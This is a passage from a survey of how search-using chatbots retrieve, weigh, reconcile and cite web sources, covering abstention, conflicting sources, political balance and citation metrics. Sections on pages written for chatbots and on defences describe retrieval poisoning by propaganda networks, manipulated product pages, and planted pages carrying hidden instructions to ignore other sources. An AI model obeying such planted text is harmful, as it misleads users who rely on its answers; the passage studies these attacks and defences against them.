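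They applied this to a model that had first been trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching. Compared with training that gave no reward for declining, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 for declining lowered wrong answers to 27.3%, but it also lowered right answers to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could make a model decline more often on subjects it knows poorly, such as minority cultures.

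### How public chatbots search

These experiments used small models and copies of Wikipedia. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what commercial chatbots do on the open web. They recruited 613 people who obtained their own chat histories under European data-protection law and donated them, which provided 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, most of them with ChatGPT. They also sent the same 1,000 opening messages to a model from each company. Half of these messages had triggered a search in the original ChatGPT conversation.

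The table shows the results of this second experiment. The last column gives a judge model's ratings of factual accuracy from 1 to 5, first with search off and then with it on. It covers only the messages where the tested model chose to search.

| Model | Messages searched | Queries per searched message | Factuality without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 2.1 | 2.81 → 3.50 |
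| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 2.4 | 3.41 → 3.29 |
| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.8 | 3.30 → 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 2.8 | 2.50 → 3.13 |

A company's hidden instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched when answering 478 messages instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the difference comes from the models.

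These rates are much higher than in everyday use. In the donated histories, about 6% of ChatGPT's replies and under 3% of Claude's involved a search. The histories go back several years, though, and searching has become more common on all four platforms. It was most common for subjects such as travel, weather and shopping, and least common for subjects such as programming and mathematics.

Search seems to have helped three of the four models and slightly lowered Claude's factuality score. But the ratings are a weak measure. In a check of 30 answers, the judge came within one point of the typical human rating only 67% of the time. The human raters also agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance. Averaging over hundreds of messages reduces random error but doesn't show that the judge was measuring factual accuracy.

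The chatbots write their own search queries, which are usually shorter than the user's message. Nearly 80% of users' messages were longer than 20 words, while almost all the queries were shorter than 15. People searching the web themselves typically type two to four words. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, whereas Claude sent one at a time. Later queries tended to add dates, places and names. For the Utah voter, the first query might be "voter registration deadline 2026" and a later one "Utah mail registration deadline November 2026", but only if the conversation or the search results had mentioned Utah.

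Amani and colleagues also split the chatbots' answers into atomic claims and looked for support, first in the pages each answer cited and then in pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in either set of pages and probably came from the model's parametric knowledge. The table shows average factuality scores in the donated conversations, with 95% confidence intervals.

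| Platform | Supported by the page cited for the claim | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 (3.36–3.59) | 2.84 (2.71–2.97) |
| Claude | 3.92 (3.56–4.30) | 3.31 (2.51–4.20) |
| Grok | 4.40 (4.21–4.58) | 3.40 (3.25–3.52) |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 (4.08–4.25) | 3.92 (3.80–4.03) |

Supported claims scored higher on every platform, though Claude's intervals overlap, so its difference could be due to chance. The judge models differed between platforms, so Grok's 4.40 doesn't show that it was more accurate than ChatGPT. The gap within each platform may also be partly an artefact of the judge using web search to rate the claims. A true claim about an obscure subject could lack support in the retrieved pages and then get a low score because the judge couldn't find any support either. Still, readers have good reason to be more careful with claims that no cited page supports.

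### Passages that don't contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

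A sufficient text can still be wrong, like the outdated federal page. The definition allows this so that a system can check for sufficiency before it answers, without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort questions from three test sets by whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer them. On MuSiQue, it was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. In such cases models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Having any text seemed to make them more willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text but only 18.6% with it. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy rose, so many of the extra answers were right, though many others were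 wrong.

A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Sometimes the models had learned the answer in training, sometimes the text supplied a missing piece, and yes-or-no questions could be answered correctly by chance. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. Declining the riskiest questions this way worked better than using confidence alone in most cases. With Gemini answering about 70% of the questions in one set, accuracy improved by more than 5%. Adding the sufficiency label did not improve results for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue.

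Even when the text contained enough information to answer the question, models still made mistakes, for example by failing to combine facts from different passages. They gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. Better retrieval alone would therefore not prevent every error. These models all date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

### Distracting passages and long prompts

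Irrelevant passages can make a model's answers worse. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RAG did slightly worse than no search on one set of multi-step questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Accuracy fell from 25.0% to 23.5% with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 22.6% with a smaller one, although RAG helped both models on simpler questions. A single search on a question with several parts tends to return passages about only some of them, and these may lead the model to a wrong answer.

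A passage can also mislead by looking like an answer. In 2024, one of Google's AI-generated search answers included the false claim that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The claim came from a book chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" The title is a rhetorical question, but a keyword search would rank the chapter highly because its title shares many words with a query about Muslim presidents.

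Adding more passages makes it more likely that the prompt contains the right one, but the model can still overlook it. Joren and colleagues cite research on this problem, known as "lost in the middle", which found that models used evidence near the start or end of a long prompt more reliably than evidence in the middle. That research also tested models that are now old. Newer models accept much longer prompts, and since 2024 leading ones have had near-perfect scores on the simplest test, finding one sentence planted in a long text. Answering a real question is harder because the evidence may be in several places, use different words from the question and be surrounded by similar passages. Neither the old failures nor the near-perfect scores show how often a current chatbot misses evidence in ordinary use.

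A system that ranks passages well can often leave out lower-ranked passages to keep the prompt short, and may lose little useful information. In Joren and colleagues' tests, raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens gave the model enough information to answer somewhat more questions, but raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

### OpenScholar

OpenScholar combines most of these methods in one system for answering questions about scientific research. Its developers at the University of Washington and Ai2 first tried giving a model Google search results, according to the university's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). The model sometimes cited only one paper, less relevant papers, or a random blog post, so the developers built their own collection of 45 million open-access papers.

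*Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes a system with a collection of about 250 million passage vectors. A retriever and a reranker, both trained on scientific text, choose passages for each question, and a language model with 8 billion parameters drafts an answer with citations. The model then writes feedback on its draft, retrieves more papers to fill the gaps, and revises the answer. The developers also used this loop to produce the model's training examples. The other parts of the system work with any language model, so the team built a second version around GPT-4o, a much larger model.

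To test OpenScholar, researchers collected about 3,000 questions from specialists in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Without retrieval, GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations. On 100 computer science questions, adding the OpenScholar pipeline raised GPT-4o's citation score, which measures how well the citations support the text, from 0.1 to 39.5 out of 100. The share of correct content also rose. OpenScholar's own small model beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, a rival system for scientific literature, by 5.5%, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

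In the expert evaluation, 16 scientists compared the systems' answers with answers by other researchers, who had spent about an hour on each.

| System | Preferred to the human answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

The rise from 32% to 70% is good evidence that the retrieval pipeline made the answers more useful, because the language model was the same. It is weaker evidence that the system outperforms researchers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) reports that the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words per answer, compared with 424 for the human answers. The OpenScholar study attributes the preference mainly to breadth and depth of information, and a researcher with more than an hour might have covered as much. Readers can also prefer a longer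 answer even when it contains more mistakes.

OpenScholar's remaining faults come from several steps. Sometimes it cites a paper that mentions a method and misses the one that introduced it, which is a ranking error. In one answer about large robotics models, it cited a model with 307 million parameters when the largest at the time had 55 billion. It can also cite a paper from memory that it never retrieved, and that paper may not exist. The public demo shows such citations without a link, so readers can spot them. Because the collection contains only open-access papers, answers are weaker in fields where most papers are behind a paywall.

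The system might avoid some of these errors if it could follow a reference back to the original paper. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents *DR Tulu* as a continuation of this work. *DR Tulu* adds multi-step search, although citations tend to become less accurate as agents run more searches.

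## What to say when sources disagree

An agent that reads more pages also finds more that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval turns up contradictory evidence a quarter of the time, even for unambiguous questions. The right response depends on the reason for the disagreement. If one page is out of date, the answer should use the newer one. If somebody planted a false page, the answer should ignore it. If informed people disagree, the answer should describe the disagreement. A system that always reported both sides would tell the Utah voter that some sources give 4 October and others 23 October, which is accurate about the sources but doesn't help the voter decide when to post the form.

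### Recognising why pages differ

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted 458 search queries by whether and why their results disagreed. For each query, two annotators read about nine Google results, labelled the query independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the label. The table lists the five types. The last column gives Gemini 3.8 Flash's F1 score, out of 100, for recognising each type, from a follow-up by Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* An F1 score is high only if the model finds most cases of a type and rarely uses the label wrongly.

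| Why the pages differ | Example question | A good answer | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | When did the Titanic set sail? | States the date without adding doubt | 72 |
| Several answers are right | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combines the answers and doesn't present them as a debate | 68 |
| Informed people disagree | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describes the views neutrally | 75 |
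| Some pages are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Gives the newest figure and may mention older ones | 66 |
| Some pages are wrong | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the wrong page | 25 |

The original question about registering by post belongs in the second row, because each state's deadline is right for that state.

Overall, the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested in 2025 chose the right type for 53% to 65% of queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70% in October 2026. Always choosing "no conflict" would score 35%. The hardest type depends on the test. Contested questions have the best score in the table, but of the four types in *ConflictRAG* (2026), its classifier did worst on them, because the line between fact and opinion is blurred.

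The score of 25 for wrong pages comes from only four queries, since ordinary search results seldom contain plain falsehoods. Khatri and colleagues therefore took 96 queries whose pages agreed and rewrote one page for each query to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the false page as misinformation in 52% of the altered sets and wrongly reported misinformation in 3% of the unaltered ones.

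Removing publication dates made no significant difference to any model, although Khatri and colleagues had also expected the dates to help models spot outdated pages. The models seem to rely on phrases such as "former" and "as of", and on the conflicting figures, so a page that states an old rule as though it still applied is harder to spot.

Models seem to write better answers when they are told the type of conflict, though the size of the gain depends on who grades the answers. Without that information, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode handled only 36% of contested questions in the recommended way. It usually gave one view, or gave several and strongly favoured one. Asking it to identify the type first raised this to 73%, and telling it the correct type raised it to 88%. Across all types and models, the average gain from being told the correct type was 24 points. Khatri and colleagues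 found a gain of only 7 points in their own run, and with a different judge model, types that a model had predicted itself didn't help at all.

### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Cattan and colleagues classify disagreements between pages. A page can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, and then the model has to judge which is more likely to be right. Suppose its memory is right with probability $m$ and the page with probability $s$, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. Then

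$$P(\text{page is right}) = \frac{s\,(1-m)}{s\,(1-m) + m\,(1-s)}$$

Suppose a page that is right 95% of the time contradicts the model's memory. If the question is about a deadline that may have changed since training, so that memory is right only half the time, the page has a 95% chance of being right. If memory is right 80% of the time, that chance falls to 83%. If the question is about something as well known as the capital of Peru, and memory is right 99% of the time, the chance falls to 16%, and the model should suspect the page. A rule such as "always trust the document" works for company policies and election law, but fails when a page contains an obvious mistake.

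*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models of the time on more than 1,200 questions about topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. The researchers altered the answer in each supplied document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. Models that had known the right answer switched to the false one more than 60% of the time. They switched less often when the false value was further from the truth, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer. Both tendencies are sensible, but they leave models vulnerable to small errors, such as a dose that is wrong by a factor of two.

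A reader usually can't tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier to identify the source from a model's internal activity. Each training example left the model only one source, because the passage either omitted a name the model could recall or included one it didn't know. The classifier distinguished the two sources with an F1 score of up to 0.96. When a model used the wrong source for the question, its error rate rose by up to 70%, though using the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer. The three models tested had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. A working version of the classifier could warn a customer that an airline chatbot's refund rule didn't come from the airline's policy.

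### What makes a page convincing to a model

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two real web extracts that supported opposite answers to questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer?" They recorded which extract each model's answer followed, then rewrote some extracts and repeated the test. Models followed an extract more often when it was more obviously relevant to the question, even if the only change was a single line stating what the text was about. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made models slightly less likely to follow the extract, although people tend to find such text more credible.

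Those models date from 2023, and *MillStone* (2025) objects that the wording of the questions may have biased the answers. The extracts also came without web addresses or dates, so the models couldn't consider who had published them.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the publisher alone affects which answer a model prefers. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a detail, such as a date of birth, of an invented person, place or product. They attributed the tables to made-up sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. The models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose "can't be answered" when offered it, although they had little basis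 for deciding.

So models do prefer some sources over others when the source is visible. That preference would help the Utah voter only if it favored the state's election office over an outdated federal page, and it may not, because both are government sources.

Larger commercial models still struggle with well-written falsehoods. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write false evidence in the style of the true evidence, including citations of experiments. GPT-5 then answered correctly 61.5% of the time, the best result of the seven models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. The supplied evidence supported about 90% of the claims in Gemini's answers, compared with 83% for GPT-5, but Gemini's answers were more often wrong because some of that evidence was false. On questions where the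 evidence had changed over time, the best score was 68.0%.

### Independent sources and copies

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one, provided that they are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is four times likelier to make it if it is true. Each independent source multiplies the odds by four:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two independent sources:}\quad & 1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16 \;\Rightarrow\; \tfrac{16}{17} \approx 94\% \\
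\text{one source and its copy:}\quad & 1 \times 4 \times 1 = 4 \;\Rightarrow\; \tfrac{4}{5} = 80\%
\end{aligned}$$

A copy doesn't change the odds, because it would repeat the original whether or not the claim was true. Even a hundred copies would leave the probability at 80%. Many sources fall between a copy and an independent report. If a newspaper makes a few calls before reprinting an agency's story, its version might double the odds, which would raise the probability from 80% to 89%.

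Schuster and colleagues found that models do almost the reverse. They set one government source against social media accounts in three ways:

- When two different accounts each supplied the same table, every model switched to the accounts' version, with an average shift of about 34 points in their favour.
- When one account supplied the same table twice, every model again switched, with an average shift of 30 points.
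- When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the average shift was only 6 points, and models kept their preference for the government.

Seeing the text twice mattered much more than whether it came from two different people. If three websites reprint the 2019 federal text and one page gives Utah's current rule, a model may treat the reprints as a three-to-one majority. This can happen without anyone intending harm, but someone who does intend harm can exploit it.

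### Pages written for chatbots

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit of a network of websites called Pravda. According to the audit, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence AI systems rather than human readers. In the tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

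Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test the following month and got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that warned about it.

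Alyukov and colleagues also offer a different explanation. Almost all of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites were responses to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. Reliable outlets hadn't covered those details, so the chatbots found little else. They call such a gap a data void, and conclude that the main problem is missing information, not manipulation. The two explanations overlap more than this conclusion suggests. Publishing millions of articles is a good way to cover questions nobody else has answered, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. Thirteen questions are also too few to settle the matter.

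Later tests point in different directions, partly because they used different questions:

- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them. The other 31% used the claims without mentioning their origin.
- The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse.
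- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, built a system for auditing chatbots on a larger scale. They found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

The rates in these tests depend heavily on how closely a question follows the propaganda. A chatbot is unlikely to repeat a planted claim when asked a general question about the war. The risk is higher when someone has just read an obscure false story and asks the chatbot to confirm it, and these users most need a correction.

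Companies also try to influence answers, a practice called generative engine optimization by analogy with search engine optimization. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found the evidence much weaker than the marketing suggests. The often-quoted gain of "up to 40%" comes from a simulation in which the model had already received the page, along with four others. It measures the page's share of the answer, not its chance of being retrieved. In a test across many subjects, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain. In another test, rewriting pages to attract citations made them harder to retrieve, and final citations fell by 6%.

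Answering the question directly and including checkable figures work best, and they also help readers. Made-up statistics can work as well. In one experiment, manipulated pages raised systems' recommendation rate for a nonexistent camera from 34% to 59%. Martinez would judge a change to a page by whether the page's facts remain true, its evidence is genuine, it contains no hidden commands to the model, and it discloses its commercial purpose.

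The number of links in an answer also doesn't show how much each page influenced it. Zhang, He and Yao (2026) found in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* that ChatGPT cited about 7 pages per question and Perplexity about 16. Each page's estimated influence, measured mainly by shared wording and repeated citation, was about four times as high in ChatGPT's answers as in Perplexity's. A bad page could therefore do more damage in an answer with fewer citations.

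### Defences and their costs

One defence against planted pages is to have the model answer from each page separately and then combine the answers. If eight of ten pages give 23 October and two give 4 October, the system answers 23 October. A planted page can change only the answer drawn from it, whereas in a shared prompt it could also include an instruction to ignore the other nine. An attacker would have to replace three of the eight correct pages to force a tie. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this method and proves that, for some questions, a small number of planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain.

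This defence runs the model once for every page. Like Lewis and colleagues' original system, it also has trouble with answers that depend on two pages together. It counts copies as separate votes, so it protects better against one planted page than against a network of them.

Another defence is to give reliable sources more weight. If there are two possible answers and the sources are independent, the best weight for a source that is right with probability $r$ is

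$$w = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A source that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so it takes eight of the weaker sources to outvote the stronger one. But somebody has to estimate $r$, which varies with the subject. The federal election agency may be right 95% of the time about federal rules and less often about one state's deadline. If a system gave every government page a weight of 2.9 and each local newspaper 0.4, the outdated page would outvote seven newspapers with the correct date.

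Reliability ratings also affect who gets heard. Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion can penalise small publishers who honestly describe their own products, while lax filters favour companies that can produce a lot of text. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be wrong about the people they have power over, and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible. For example, an official denial of abuse in a prison shouldn't automatically outweigh several prisoners' accounts.

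Removing duplicates would deal with simple copying, but software has trouble recognising paraphrases. Schuster and colleagues instead trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. Without the training, telling models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough. The test used tidy tables about invented subjects, so it is unclear how well the method would work on ordinary web pages.

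### Questions that remain in dispute

Sources can be current, honest and independent and still disagree, as they do on whether voters should have to show photo identification. A chatbot asked that question could give one answer, describe several views, or decline to answer.

A single answer is clear, and it suits a question that only looks contested. But on a question of values, it gives one company's model influence over very many people. Describing several views leaves the decision to the reader, but it makes the answer longer and may not help someone who wants a recommendation. Declining to answer avoids taking sides but withholds undisputed facts, such as which states now require identification to vote. Wan and colleagues also mention asking what the reader cares about. This works better for choosing between electric cars than for questions about elections.

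Cattan and colleagues recommend a neutral summary of the views. Such a summary can favor one side even if every sentence in it is true. Yang and colleagues estimated how unevenly sources contributed to a model's summary of opposing perspectives, on a scale from 0 (equal contributions) to 100 (one source supplied everything). GPT-5 scored 29.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.9. With only two sources, a score of 30 would mean a split of 65% to 35%. The measure agreed only moderately with human judgments, but the two human judges also agreed only moderately with each other.

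Part of the imbalance comes from the order of the sources. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document contributed 69% of the summary content. A search engine that ranks one side's pages higher could therefore tilt an answer toward that side, even if the model had no political leaning.

### Measuring political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, and both use a language model as the judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from a loaded liberal wording through a neutral one to a loaded conservative wording. The judge looks for five faults:

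- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- declining to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The models showed almost no bias on neutral questions and some on loaded ones, most of all on strongly worded liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of all answers were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate.

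Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally engaged and equally well argued. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The judge ranked two competitors above both Claude models, which makes simple favouritism a less likely explanation for the results.

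A model can get a high score even if some of its answers aren't balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 46%. When someone asked for a one-sided essay, the models often wrote one, and they argued either side about equally well. This treats users with opposite requests fairly, but a person who reads only one of the essays sees only one side.

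Both tests concentrate on US politics, and the models they covered are now a year old. Neither test checks whether the answers are true, so a model that invented equally persuasive statistics for each party would do well on Anthropic's test.

### False balance and hidden bias

Critics say neutral summaries can make a settled question look open. Alyukov and colleagues, for example, found thirty answers that linked to Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim. About a third of those treated the sites' stories as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave the propaganda some credibility even though the chatbot hadn't endorsed it.

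Defenders can reply that this is a classification mistake rather than a flaw in neutrality. Cattan and colleagues reserve the neutral summary for questions on which sources truly disagree, and recommend ignoring sources that are wrong. A chatbot can also divide a question into parts. It should report the best estimates of how many eligible voters lack photo identification and how often people impersonate other voters, even if one party dislikes them, because these are matters of evidence. It can describe both positions on how to weigh a small risk of fraud against a small risk of turning away a legitimate voter, because that is a matter of values. This defence depends on recognising the type of dispute, though, and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the wrong type for 30% of queries.

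The opposite complaint is that a neutral tone hides someone's decisions about which questions count as settled, which positions to mention, and which words to use for them. Khatri and colleagues warn that software for classifying disagreements could also help suppress minority views. A tool that labels an unpopular but well-supported position as misinformation would remove it from the answer, and the reader wouldn't know it existed.

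Companies can answer that they publish their tests, so outsiders can repeat them and object to the choices. Publishing the tests helps expose bias between the two sides that a test compares. It does little to reveal the omission of a position that neither large US party holds, because a model could leave that position out of every answer and still get a perfect score for even-handedness. Naming the sources behind each view would let readers notice some omissions, as a list of search results does. A chatbot can also state its own judgment, for example by saying which part of the question it treats as settled and why, so that readers can challenge it.

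## Citations that support what they are attached to

Citing sources helps readers only if each source contains what the answer attributes to it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this requirement into a test called AIS ("attributable to identified sources"). A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it when "According to this source" is added to the beginning.

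### The "according to" test

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be checked alone because it doesn't say who "he" is, so an evaluator first restates it in full as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 supports this claim, although the reader has to subtract one date from the other.

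In Rashkin and colleagues' studies, annotators first decided whether they could understand each answer on its own, before they saw its source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in whatever the answer leaves unclear. An answer then passed only if the source supported all of it.

AIS deliberately ignores whether the source is any good, so an answer that takes its deadline from the outdated federal page still passes.

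### Citation recall and precision

AIS relies on human judges. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced an automatic benchmark called ALCE. It has 3,000 questions, and a system must find 100-word passages, write an answer and cite passages for each sentence. A separate model then checks for entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Let $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the passages $C$, read together, entail the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence $s$ that cites the passages $C$,

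$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \iff C \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C, s) = 1$$

A single citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

A citation $c$ has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

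Suppose a chatbot gives the Utah voter this answer of three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline for registering by post in Utah is 5 pm on 23 October. | Utah's election calendar; VoteAmerica's advice on postmarks | 1 | 1; 0 |
| If you miss it, you can still register at the polls with two pieces of identification. | Utah's registration page | 1 | 1 |
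| If you are overseas, your form must be postmarked by 23 October. | Federal Voting Assistance Program's Utah page | 0 | 0 |

The calendar alone supports the first sentence, so the VoteAmerica citation is irrelevant. The federal page in the last row says forms must arrive by 23 October, which contradicts the sentence. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), which also uses ALCE, combines the two in a harmonic mean, which here is 57%.

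Under AIS, the first two sentences pass, once the evaluator replaces "it" in the second with the deadline. The unnecessary VoteAmerica link does not affect the result. The third sentence fails, and because Rashkin and colleagues' annotators judged whole answers, the whole answer would fail too.

ALCE's rule gives no credit for partial support. If two pages each support half of a sentence, both citations count as precise, because removing either one would leave half the sentence unsupported. But if the sentence also contains one unsupported detail, both citations score zero. Human judges gave credit for partial support when the cited pages together supported the sentence, which may be why the automatic verdicts matched theirs less often on precision (78%) than on recall (85%).

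A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also score fluency and correctness.

In 2023, ChatGPT's citation recall was 74% on ambiguous factual questions, 51% on questions asking for an explanation, and 21% on questions that needed a list. Having it write four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatic recall raised the scores, but part of the gain came from picking answers that the automatic scorer overrated. In the human check on the factual questions, recall rose by 8.6 points when scored automatically and by 4.6 when judged by people.

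### Citing before, during or after writing

Many systems have the model cite as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model adds those numbers to its sentences.

Other systems select the evidence first. The model copies out the relevant sentences from its sources and writes the answer from those, so each sentence of the answer keeps the citations of the text behind it. If the answer displays the copied text as a quotation, a simple program can check that the source contains it, although even an exact quotation may not support the claim next to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the share of models' clinical claims that had a quotation that passed such a check. With the strictest method of matching quotations to claims, the share was 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and 97.9% for Claude Opus 5, but 50.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

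A system can also add citations afterwards, by searching for a passage that matches each finished sentence. In Gao and colleagues' tests, citation recall on the factual questions was 27% when ChatGPT wrote from memory and software then attached the closest passage, compared with 74% when ChatGPT cited passages as it wrote. The answers written from memory were often right but didn't resemble any passage the software had retrieved.

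In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) got better results from adding citations after the answer was written than from citing while writing. The methods that did better search for evidence and verify each link. Nearly all the methods ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer, and correctness combines the citations' precision and recall against the same reference list. Each pair gives the result for citing while writing, then the result for citing afterwards.

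| Test | Coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% → 75% | 21% → 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% → 78% | 12% → 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% → 99% | 27% → 26% |
| FEVER (checking single claims) | 27% → 74% | 94% → 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off, in which citing after writing covers more and citing while writing is more precise. The table shows a clear trade-off only on FEVER, and even those figures are puzzling. The researchers define coverage and recall almost identically, and a recall of 27% would limit correctness to 43%, so they must have calculated coverage and recall differently.

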